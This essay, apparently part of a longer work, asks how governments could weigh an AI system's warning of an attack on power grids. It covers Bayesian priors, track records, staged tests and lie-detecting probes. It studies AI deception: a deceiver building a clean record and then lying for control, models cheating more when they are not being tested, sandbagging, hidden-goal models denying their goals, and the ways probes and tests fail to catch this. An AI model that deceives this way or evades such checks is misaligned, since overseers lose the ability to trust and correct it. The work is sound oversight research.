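Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders and found them more candid than the theory predicts. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it. On a scale where 1 means a message reveals everything, the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12 (excluding one model that often broke the format rules), while the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. This candour may not extend to more capable systems or higher stakes. The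 models trained for step-by-step reasoning were capable of the strategic behaviour but didn't use it without a hint. When the researchers told them how many ranges to use, they stated the correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages.

A sender may have more influence if it can commit in advance to a rule for what it will disclose. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI system that can make such a commitment and a person trying to guess a string of ones and zeros. The system's goal is for the person to guess "one" as often as possible. When it follows a rule that best serves this goal, the person can expect at most one and a half times as many correct guesses as they would make without its help.

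### Flawed arguments

The claimant might give the governments a long analysis concluding that an attack is 99.9% certain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is really the probability of the event if the argument is sound. With X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

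Their main example is a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The true risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The same formula reduces very high estimates. If a claimant puts the probability of an attack at 99.9%, and the engineers are 90% sure that its analysis is sound and would otherwise put the probability at 6%, the combined estimate is about 90.5% (0.999 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1). If the claimant raised its figure to 99.9999%, the result would barely change.

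Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside, but the governments cannot, so 90% confidence in the analysis is hard to justify. If the analysis is sound, the attack is almost certain, so the governments cannot be much more confident in the analysis than in the attack. Unless the engineers can check its steps, the analysis is forgeable evidence, because a deceiver could write one that looked just as convincing. Under the original assumptions, the probability that an unchecked analysis is sound is therefore about 16% at most.

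An honest argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. Ord and colleagues use the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as an example of a faulty model. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out one form of lithium's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In the grid analysis, the claimant could add up the electrical loads correctly and still misunderstand how the attackers make decisions.

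To estimate how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals. It estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers never attract attention. A second argument can reduce the risk of error if it is independent of the first, but two arguments from the same claimant are not independent if the claimant is lying.

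### Whether greater ability helps

A more capable system should make fewer mistakes at each step, but it can also build longer arguments. An argument with 30 steps and a 0.1% chance of error at each has about a 3% chance of containing an error. If a better system reduced the error rate to 0.01% but used 1,000 steps, the chance would be about 9.5%.

Toby Ord later found a similar pattern in how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a human. On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes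 on, but objects that differences between tasks could produce the same data. A declining chance of failure would make long arguments less fragile, though completing a task is only a rough guide to producing a sound argument.

Mathematics offers more direct evidence that a system can solve problems that defeated specialists and still get a sign wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. That is about 0.4% of the manuscripts, within the range that Ord and colleagues cite for human authors, although one day is very little time to find errors.

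Software can catch slips of this kind when a proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) notes that none of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. But such code may prove something other than what the paper concludes. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to get it accepted.

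Even a perfectly competent claimant could lie. If a sincere claimant raised false alarms in only 1 month in 10,000, the posterior after a bare warning would rise from 6% to about 14%. If it never raised one, the posterior would be 16%, the same limit as with the best forgeable evidence. Beyond that point, greater ability would not make an honest claimant more believable, and it may help a dishonest one hide the flaws in its argument.

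### Where the prior comes from

A critic could object that the 6% is arbitrary because nobody knows the probability of an attack that has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession shows how serious this problem is. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1 in *n* + 2 on the next trial. If the grids have operated for thirty years, or 360 months, without such an attack, the prior for the next month is 1 in 362, and a bare warning raises the probability to about 64%. The rule assumes that every possible monthly rate of attack was equally likely before the thirty years began, and a critic can reject that too.

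*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a similar objection about the risks of AI by comparing them with the risk to the space shuttle *Challenger*, for which there were also no large statistical trials. It argues that people managing risks often have to use imprecise and disputed estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. This explains why the governments need some prior, but not which one they should use.

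In the numerical example, with the other assumptions unchanged, a warning without evidence makes the attack more likely than not only if its prior probability is above about 1 in 640. With the best forgeable evidence, the threshold is about 1 in 1,900. Ministers who put the prior at 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000 can therefore agree that the attack is probably not coming. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, their disagreement affects whether they should expect the attack.

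The size of the claimed catastrophe should not settle whether to act on the warning either. Laplace discussed an argument that people should obey witnesses who promise infinitely many happy lives, because even a tiny chance of such a reward outweighs whatever they give up by obeying. He answered that such a huge promise makes the witnesses less credible, since witnesses who want obedience have a strong reason to promise as much as possible. A superintelligence that wanted control of the grids would have a similar reason to exaggerate the attack.

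The governments are unlikely to improve their estimate of the prior much in thirty days. They may be able to learn more about the chance of deception, for instance by looking inside the system for signs that it disbelieves its own warning. If the inspection lowered their estimate of that chance from 1% to 0.1%, an unsupported warning would be worth little more than before, but the system's records and analysis would become much stronger evidence.

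## What a record of past accuracy shows

So far the governments have had to assume how often the claimant raises false alarms and how likely it is to be a deceiver. A record of its earlier reports would let them measure how often it is wrong, just as Goldman's novice can check an astronomer's eclipse predictions. The record would be much less useful for judging whether the claimant is a deceiver.

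### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell anyone which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards telling one day from another. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the claimant makes three forecasts for the coming week:

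| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% that a transformer will fail | It fails | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% that a power line will overload | It does not | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% that a storm will cut a cable | It does not | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is 0.18. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the rain forecaster scores 0.21.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) scored three older language models on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, where lower is better, while the site's human forecasters together scored 0.084. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. In a system that watches for attacks, that bias would produce false alarms.

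The events had already happened when Spiro asked about them, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Excluding the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence worsened their scores to between 0.212 and 0.248. That comparison is too harsh on the models, because removing a forecaster's best answers worsens the score even if no answers were in the training data. Governments can avoid the problem by counting only forecasts that the claimant made before the event.

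Scores are harder to interpret when the event is very rare. If a threat exists in 1 month in 10,000, a forecaster who always puts the chance at zero scores 0.0001, which looks almost perfect. A sincere claimant with the rates in the numerical example would score about 0.001 if it stated certainty whenever it warned and a zero chance otherwise. That is ten times worse, even though it would detect 95% of the threats. If it gave each warning the correct probability of 8.7%, it would score about 0.00009, slightly better than the forecaster who never warns. Detecting so small a difference would take an enormous number of months.

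### The rule of three

The governments can still count the months in which there was no threat and the claimant raised no alarm. If its false alarm rate is *p* per month, the probability of *n* such months in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

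*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, meaning that if the rate were higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

To show that false alarms occur in no more than 1 month in 1,000, the claimant would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without a false alarm. A single false alarm would extend the wait to about 395 years. Thirty years without a false alarm would rule out only rates above 1 month in 120. At that rate, a warning alone would raise the probability of a threat to about 1%, compared with 6% at a rate of 1 month in 1,000.

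The rule also assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate. Running 250 copies of the claimant for a year would produce 3,000 months of records, but copies watching the same grids would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. An update to the system could change the rate, and then the count would have to start again.

### Smaller reports as a substitute

The claimant could build a record much faster by reporting smaller dangers, such as individual software flaws. Finding a flaw takes some of the same abilities as detecting a planned attack on the grids, including reading code, working out what an attacker could do with it, and telling harmless oddities from threats. Engineers can often check a report within days, so they might collect 3,000 results in months.

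An error rate measured on one kind of question may not hold for another. Le Verrier correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but was wrong when he predicted another planet to explain Mercury's orbit. Similarly, someone can find flaws in code without being able to judge whether an attacker intends to use them.

The share of reports that turn out to be true also depends on how common the reported thing is. In the numerical example, a warning has a likelihood ratio of about 638, which turns a prior of 1 in 10,000 into a posterior of 6%. The same ratio would turn a prior of 1 in 40 into 94%. A system could therefore be equally skilled at detecting something common and something rare, yet be right in 94% of its reports about the first and 6% of its reports about the second.

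There is already a large record of machine reports about software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to look for security flaws. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
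| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. The remaining 5.8% is an error rate far above 1 in 1,000, though it is measured per report rather than per month. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without the outside check.

In its critical review *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, and questions how the confirmation rate could be so high. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the review with the dashboard, whose larger figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger. Cornelißen also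 notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain the review's sharp tone but does not make its numbers wrong.

The duplicates matter less here than VulnCheck suggests. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmation rate counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer does not plan to fix it. The rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the models' reports are true, though a poor one of how much the project has improved security. The firms have reviewed only 17% of the findings, which is a more serious limitation. Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws, so the unreviewed findings may be less reliable.

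Results were much worse for one project, the data-transfer program curl. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of them, of which it had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and left nine undecided. Results from one program cannot overturn the overall rate, but they show how far that rate can vary.

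The models also overstated severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%. If the grid claimant had a similar record, the governments might believe that the attack was real but doubt that it would disable several countries.

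Human checking limits how quickly such a record can grow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that on one benchmark, language models went from finding under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws the company's models had found. Confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, but a machine can still produce reports faster than people can confirm them.

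### A real danger and an imminent one

As far as anyone knows, attackers never use most software flaws. Between January and mid-November 2026, the public catalogue of flaws gained more than 100,000 entries (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of the year was 1.4% of the number newly published. The share was almost the same for flaws found with the help of AI, with 14 out of 1,061 known to be exploited.

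An even smaller share is exploited quickly. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the half-year, which at a ratio of 1.4% implies about 35,000 published ones. Attackers were known to have exploited roughly 200 of the published flaws, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. The machine's reports that a flaw existed were right about 94% of the time when outside firms reviewed them, but a claim that attackers would use a particular flaw within a month of its publication would, without further evidence, be right less than 1% of the time.

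These figures are uncertain because some attacks go unnoticed, others come later, and prompt repairs may have prevented some, which is the averted-disaster problem again. The counts also vary by source. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's figure of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Garrity's total averages more than 80 a month. Both counts are rising but remain very small compared with the number of flaws recorded.

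A specific warning can be true even when the base rate is low. The grid claimant may have intercepted messages in which attackers discuss the faulty control unit, and there is no such evidence for most flaws in the catalogue. But the governments should not treat the claimant's record of finding real flaws as a record of predicting attacks, because Anthropic's ledger contains no attack predictions.

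The claimant could start building a record of past accuracy. Each month it could state the probability that attackers will exploit each of several thousand newly published flaws, and the engineers could calculate its Brier score as the attacks came to light. It could keep the forecasts secret until then by publishing only a hash of each, a short code computed from the text. Anyone could later recompute the code to confirm that the text had not changed. Anthropic's ledger already does this for unpublished flaws. Garrity found a median delay of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation, so thirty days would give only a partial result. Governments that wanted such a record in an emergency would have to start collecting it beforehand.

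### Friends and patient enemies

Even a perfect record leaves the claimant's motive in doubt. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who repeatedly relies on an informant without knowing whether the informant is a friend, who wants the same outcomes as the listener, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each decision, the listener learns whether the report was true. A listener who catches an enemy lying will not believe it again, so an enemy can benefit from lying only once. An enemy therefore has a reason to tell the truth when the stakes are low and save its lie for when they are high.

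Suppose the governments will make three decisions worth 1 unit each and then one worth 100, and that an enemy loses whatever they gain. If it lies about the first decision, it gains 1 and the governments ignore it afterwards. If it tells the truth three times and then lies, it loses 3 and gains 100. Before the last decision, its record is identical to a friend's:

P(three true reports | friend) ÷ P(three true reports | enemy) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

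If the governments initially thought there was a 1% chance that the informant was an enemy, they should still think so. A hundred more true reports about small matters would not change that, provided the last decision was important enough for an enemy to wait for.

The same record can be strong evidence of competence. Suppose a capable system would get all three reports right 90% of the time, and an incapable one 10%. The likelihood ratio for capability is then 9, whether the system is benign or hostile. But greater competence removes only honest mistakes, so the 1% chance of deception would still limit the probability that an unsupported warning is true to 16%.

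The governments might try to expose an enemy by raising the stakes gradually. An enemy that lies about a decision worth 10 gains 10. If it tells the truth, it loses 10, so waiting to lie is better only if the next decision is worth more than 20. As long as each decision is worth less than twice the previous one, an enemy does best to lie immediately.

This might work against a rival that dislikes helping. But an AI system that wants control of the grids may not care whether engineers repair a web browser, so it could make thousands of true reports without giving up anything it values. Control of several national grids is also worth far more than twice as much as any software flaw it is likely to have reported.

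A record is evidence about motive only if it includes occasions on which a deceiver would probably have lied. Suppose half of all deceivers would have lied on some earlier occasion, but the claimant did not. The likelihood ratio in favour of sincerity is 2, so the chance that the claimant is a deceiver falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The best forgeable evidence could then raise the probability of the threat to about 28%, instead of 16%.

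### Behaviour under test

The governments could stage such opportunities. They could replay old grid data as if it were live, offer the claimant control of a simulated grid, and see whether it invents an attack to gain that control. A computer might simulate 3,000 months in a few days. The results would be evidence about motive only if the claimant could not tell a test from a real situation, or behaved the same way in both.

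Some recent models do behave differently when told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how two Claude models handled a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and these figures come from a single task. If they are right, the governments could not assume that a test that worked on one version would work on the next.

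*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it the test's purpose did. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one shifted performance in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also stated what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had such a large effect.

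*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models do both. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema notes, the report does not establish whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

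A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Given one test prompt and one real conversation, the best probe for each model could tell them apart more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that it had recognised the test. The probes may partly have detected differences in how people write test questions and ordinary messages, so the result does not prove that the models believed they were in a test. But it does mean the governments could not take the claimant's silence as proof that a rehearsal had fooled it.

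A staged grid emergency would be especially hard to pass off as real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the dangerous situations researchers want to test arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so a model could reasonably suspect a test. A claimant that had never encountered a real attack on several national grids would be suspicious of a simulated one, however realistic the data looked.

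An AI could also mistake real conditions for a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told they were talking to real users still put the chance of being in a test at 15% to 55%. A superintelligence that mistook live grid data for an exercise might report an attack on weak evidence because it thought its examiners wanted it to. The governments would receive the same false warning as if it were trying to gain control.

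## Inspecting the system for signs that it believes its own warning

A claimant that has passed every rehearsal may still lie about the real grids. The engineers could try to check for this by examining its activations, the intermediate numbers an AI model computes to produce each word. These may differ depending on whether the model believes what it is saying. Evidence that the claimant disbelieved its own warning would give the governments a strong reason to reject it, but if the engineers found that it believed the warning, the governments would still have to determine whether the warning was correct.

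### Honesty and truthfulness

Friedl and colleagues define both terms for questions that ask for the value of some variable, such as the wind speed or whether an attack is coming. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if the system, given what it has observed, considers no other value more probable. With P<sub>A</sub> for the system's own probabilities, an answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest when, for every alternative *y′*:

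P<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y′* | observations)

The definition fits warnings imperfectly. If the governments asked whether an attack was coming, a claimant that put the chance at 40% could honestly answer "no", even though the governments would want to know about a 40% chance. They should ask for the probability instead.

Even a perfect lie detector would leave the 990 honest false alarms in the numerical example, so the probability of a threat would rise only from 6% to just under 9%.

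Friedl and colleagues also prove that honesty and truthfulness can coincide. In suitable environments, if the available evidence allows a correct guess, a system's best guesses are always correct above some level of capability. A superintelligence might reach that level for a flaw in a control unit that it can examine, but it might never do so for what the attackers intend, because they could still change their minds.

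### Latent knowledge

If the system knows whether an attack is coming, its developers would like to train it to say so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Its developers use the predictions to choose actions whose results look good, but some actions would look good only because they involve tampering with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict the resulting picture, but the tampering isn't visible in the picture. The problem is to get the model to report what it knows about events the cameras miss.

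Malicious software on the grids could create the same situation by sending normal readings to the control room while it opened the breakers. A system that knew about the software could correctly predict that the control room's screens would look normal.

The obvious approach is to reward a system for answers that people judge correct. According to Friedl and colleagues, this could produce either of two systems. An honest reporter gives its own best guess, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that its evaluators would believe. Suppose developers train a system to label code as correct or faulty, and an engineer supplies the right label every time. The system might learn to recognise faulty code or to predict what the engineer would say. Nobody could tell which from its answers until it met code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

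The grid engineers have found nothing wrong, so a simulator would probably tell them that no attack was coming, even if it had evidence of one. A warning that contradicts the engineers is therefore some evidence that the claimant is not a simulator, unless the warning comes with records they would find convincing. The greater danger is that a simulator would fail to warn them of a real attack.

Under the paper's impossibility theorem, no training that relies only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. If the evaluators make no mistakes on the training questions, the reporter and the simulator earn the same reward, and a procedure that selects only for reward may produce either one. If the evaluators make errors in a pattern that a system can learn, only simulators earn the highest possible reward.

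The theorem assumes that the evaluators would make mistakes on some questions outside the training set, which is surely true of people questioning a superintelligence. Its other assumptions are less secure. It applies only to systems that perform perfectly by the standard the training rewards. It assumes that the training procedure does not favour one such system over another, though real procedures might. It also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which rules out alien concepts.

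Even then, the theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely that is. It also does not settle whether developers could do better by examining a system's internals. The reporter and the simulator give the same answers in training but may compute those answers differently.

### How a probe works

The usual tool for detecting such a difference is a probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to train one. The researchers take about 200 factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal." They give the model each statement twice as if it were the model's own reply, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive.

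They then record the activations at one layer of the model. They leave out the last five tokens (words or parts of words), so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the finished statement is true. Finally, they fit a formula that predicts from the activations which instruction the model received:

P(deceptive) = σ(*w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*)

Each *h* is an activation. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model had only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 1 and the probability about 73%. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer.

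Researchers must also choose a threshold above which a score counts as a lie. They often set it so that the probe flags only 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests. Activations differ between models, so the researchers would normally have to train a probe on activations from the system making the claim, and its developer would have to give them access.

### One denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false. They used a much larger and more varied set of examples, called FIBS, with 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. In many transcripts, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. Each falsehood contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier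 in the conversation, so a reader can recognise it without examining the model.

The harder test used lies that no reader could recognise. Researchers had fine-tuned several copies of an open model to pursue hidden goals and deny having them. Two of these models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts would not reveal which one it was. Their best probe, a small neural network that reads six layers at once, flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

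The study measured its probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would score 50%. The probe scored above 90% on five of the eight hidden-goal models, 81% and 83% on two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 63% on one that deliberately did badly at maths. The researchers also tested Chinese models that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. Every type of probe they tried scored at least 98% on all but the smallest of these models.

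### What an "honest" reading is worth

Suppose the engineers run such a probe while the claimant issues its warning, and it works as well as it did on the two denials. The numerical example then gives these counts:

| | All warnings | Probe reads "honest" | Probe reads "lying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| Honest false alarms | 990 | 960 | 30 |
| Lies | 500 | 30 | 470 |
| Probability that the threat exists | 6% | 8.5% | 0.6% |

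An "honest" reading lowers the chance that the system is a deceiver from about 32% to 3%. It does little to raise the chance that the warning is true, because nearly all the remaining false warnings are honest mistakes. A "lying" reading makes the threat about a tenth as likely as before.

The probe would be more useful on a claimant that made fewer mistakes. If a sincere claimant raised a false alarm in only 1 month in 10,000, an "honest" reading would raise the probability of a threat from 14% to about 42%. The reading would also be stronger evidence if other evidence had ruled out honest mistakes.

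A small experiment suggests that a model's internal activity can look much the same when it is honestly mistaken as when it is right. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained one model to answer simple questions correctly by default and wrongly when a trigger word appeared. A second model learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma then measured how much of each model's internal activity lay outside its eight strongest patterns. The figure was 0.165 when the first model gave wrong answers, 0.076 when it gave right ones, and 0.077 when the second model gave the same wrong answers.

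The evidence is thin because these results come from a few dozen facts and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In another small model, the measure also rose when the model was guessing. An honest system that was unsure of its forecast might therefore appear to be lying.

### Too few known lies

The counts in the table apply to the claimant only if the probe works as well on it as on the models in the study. To test this, the engineers would need statements by the claimant that they knew to be lies. By the rule of three, the probe would have to catch about 300 known lies in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

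Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack trustworthy examples of strategic deception, even for present models. Strategic deception means trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something, and some apparent cases may instead be reflexes. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to mislead them.

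Other cases may be role-play. In one test, a model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included "I snap to attention", as if it were writing a story. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had really changed its belief about its own identity, so it would probably be wrong to label its answers as lies.

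People infer beliefs from desires and actions together. A dog that wants food and runs to the kitchen probably believes there is food in the kitchen. This inference is difficult to make for an AI system, because nobody is sure what desires, if any, to attribute to it, and in a conversation it does little except talk. Asking it what it believes will not help if it is lying.

### Probes that learn something else

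Even if the labels are correct, a probe may learn some other difference between the lies and the honest answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples that separated truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compared (13), which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with [11], which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the probes tended to rate (13) as less truthful than [11], and the remaining probe failed a different test.

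These probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience. If the claimant invented an attack because its assigned task called for it, such a probe might label the warning honest because the claimant was obeying. The researchers built a new probe using training examples that included instructions to answer falsely, and it passed all their tests. They expect that other misleading patterns remain.

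Probes also transfer badly between kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four kinds, including false claims to be human and false denials of knowing something dangerous. Probes trained on other kinds of lie had average AUROCs of 41% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained and tested on the same kind averaged 93%. The activations contained the information, but the transferred probes had learned the wrong pattern.

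Natarajan and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Their best single probe raised the average AUROC across ten sets of examples from 69% to 72%. Choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised it to 80%. They wrote training instructions for sixteen kinds of deception, including false alarms. The engineers could use the false-alarm instructions to train a probe, but they would still need genuine examples of false alarms to test it on.

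Lies that nobody requested may be the hardest to catch. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe detected lies told on instruction almost perfectly. But it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from a smaller model (8 billion parameters) and 2% from a larger one (70 billion). The missed lies were subtle, so the paper does not present the low rates as strong evidence that the probe is broken. A superintelligence's lies might be subtle too. If a probe caught only 2% of the claimant's lies, 490 of the 500 would remain, and an "honest" reading would leave the probability of a threat at about 6%.

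The UK's AI Security Institute obtained similarly poor results with models that had hidden goals and had learned to lie during training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning had median scores of 81% to 85% on lies told on instruction. On the hidden-goal models, they scored 50% to 65%, where guessing scores 50%. The researchers concluded that such detectors might help an investigation but could not justify high confidence about what a model believes. The governments would want that confidence before they relied on the claimant's sincerity.

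### What a broader probe changes

The FIBS study bears directly on this result because seven of its eight hidden-goal models came from Cooney and colleagues. Its probes did much better on most of these models after training on 28 varied families of examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that variety helps. Probes trained on narrower sets missed lies told to please the user, but one trained on every kind of example in the study did well on all of them. The FIBS result is stronger in one respect, since its training examples included no denials by the hidden-goal models.

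The work by Hollinsworth and colleagues only partly answers the objections of Smith and colleagues. Because it looks for statements the model believes are false, it doesn't have to prove that the model intends to deceive, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. When their probe failed on the model that did badly at maths, Hollinsworth and colleagues argued that the model might not have believed it had the hidden goal. They had some evidence for this, since the AUROC rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But if researchers can explain a probe's failures by doubting the labels, they need a way to check the labels that doesn't depend on the probe.

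The choice of examples may also have made the task easier, because the researchers kept a lie only if another AI system could detect it from the model's written reasoning. The models were also not very good at hiding their lies. A simpler method was to ask each model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

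One of the eight models pursued its goal only with business customers. It steered them towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. It behaved normally with customers on the free service, and also denied having the goal if they asked. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopted with free customers did not believe it had the goal. The claimant might similarly pass an inspection in a laboratory and then lie to ministers, so engineers would have to read the claimant's activations while it was giving the actual warning.

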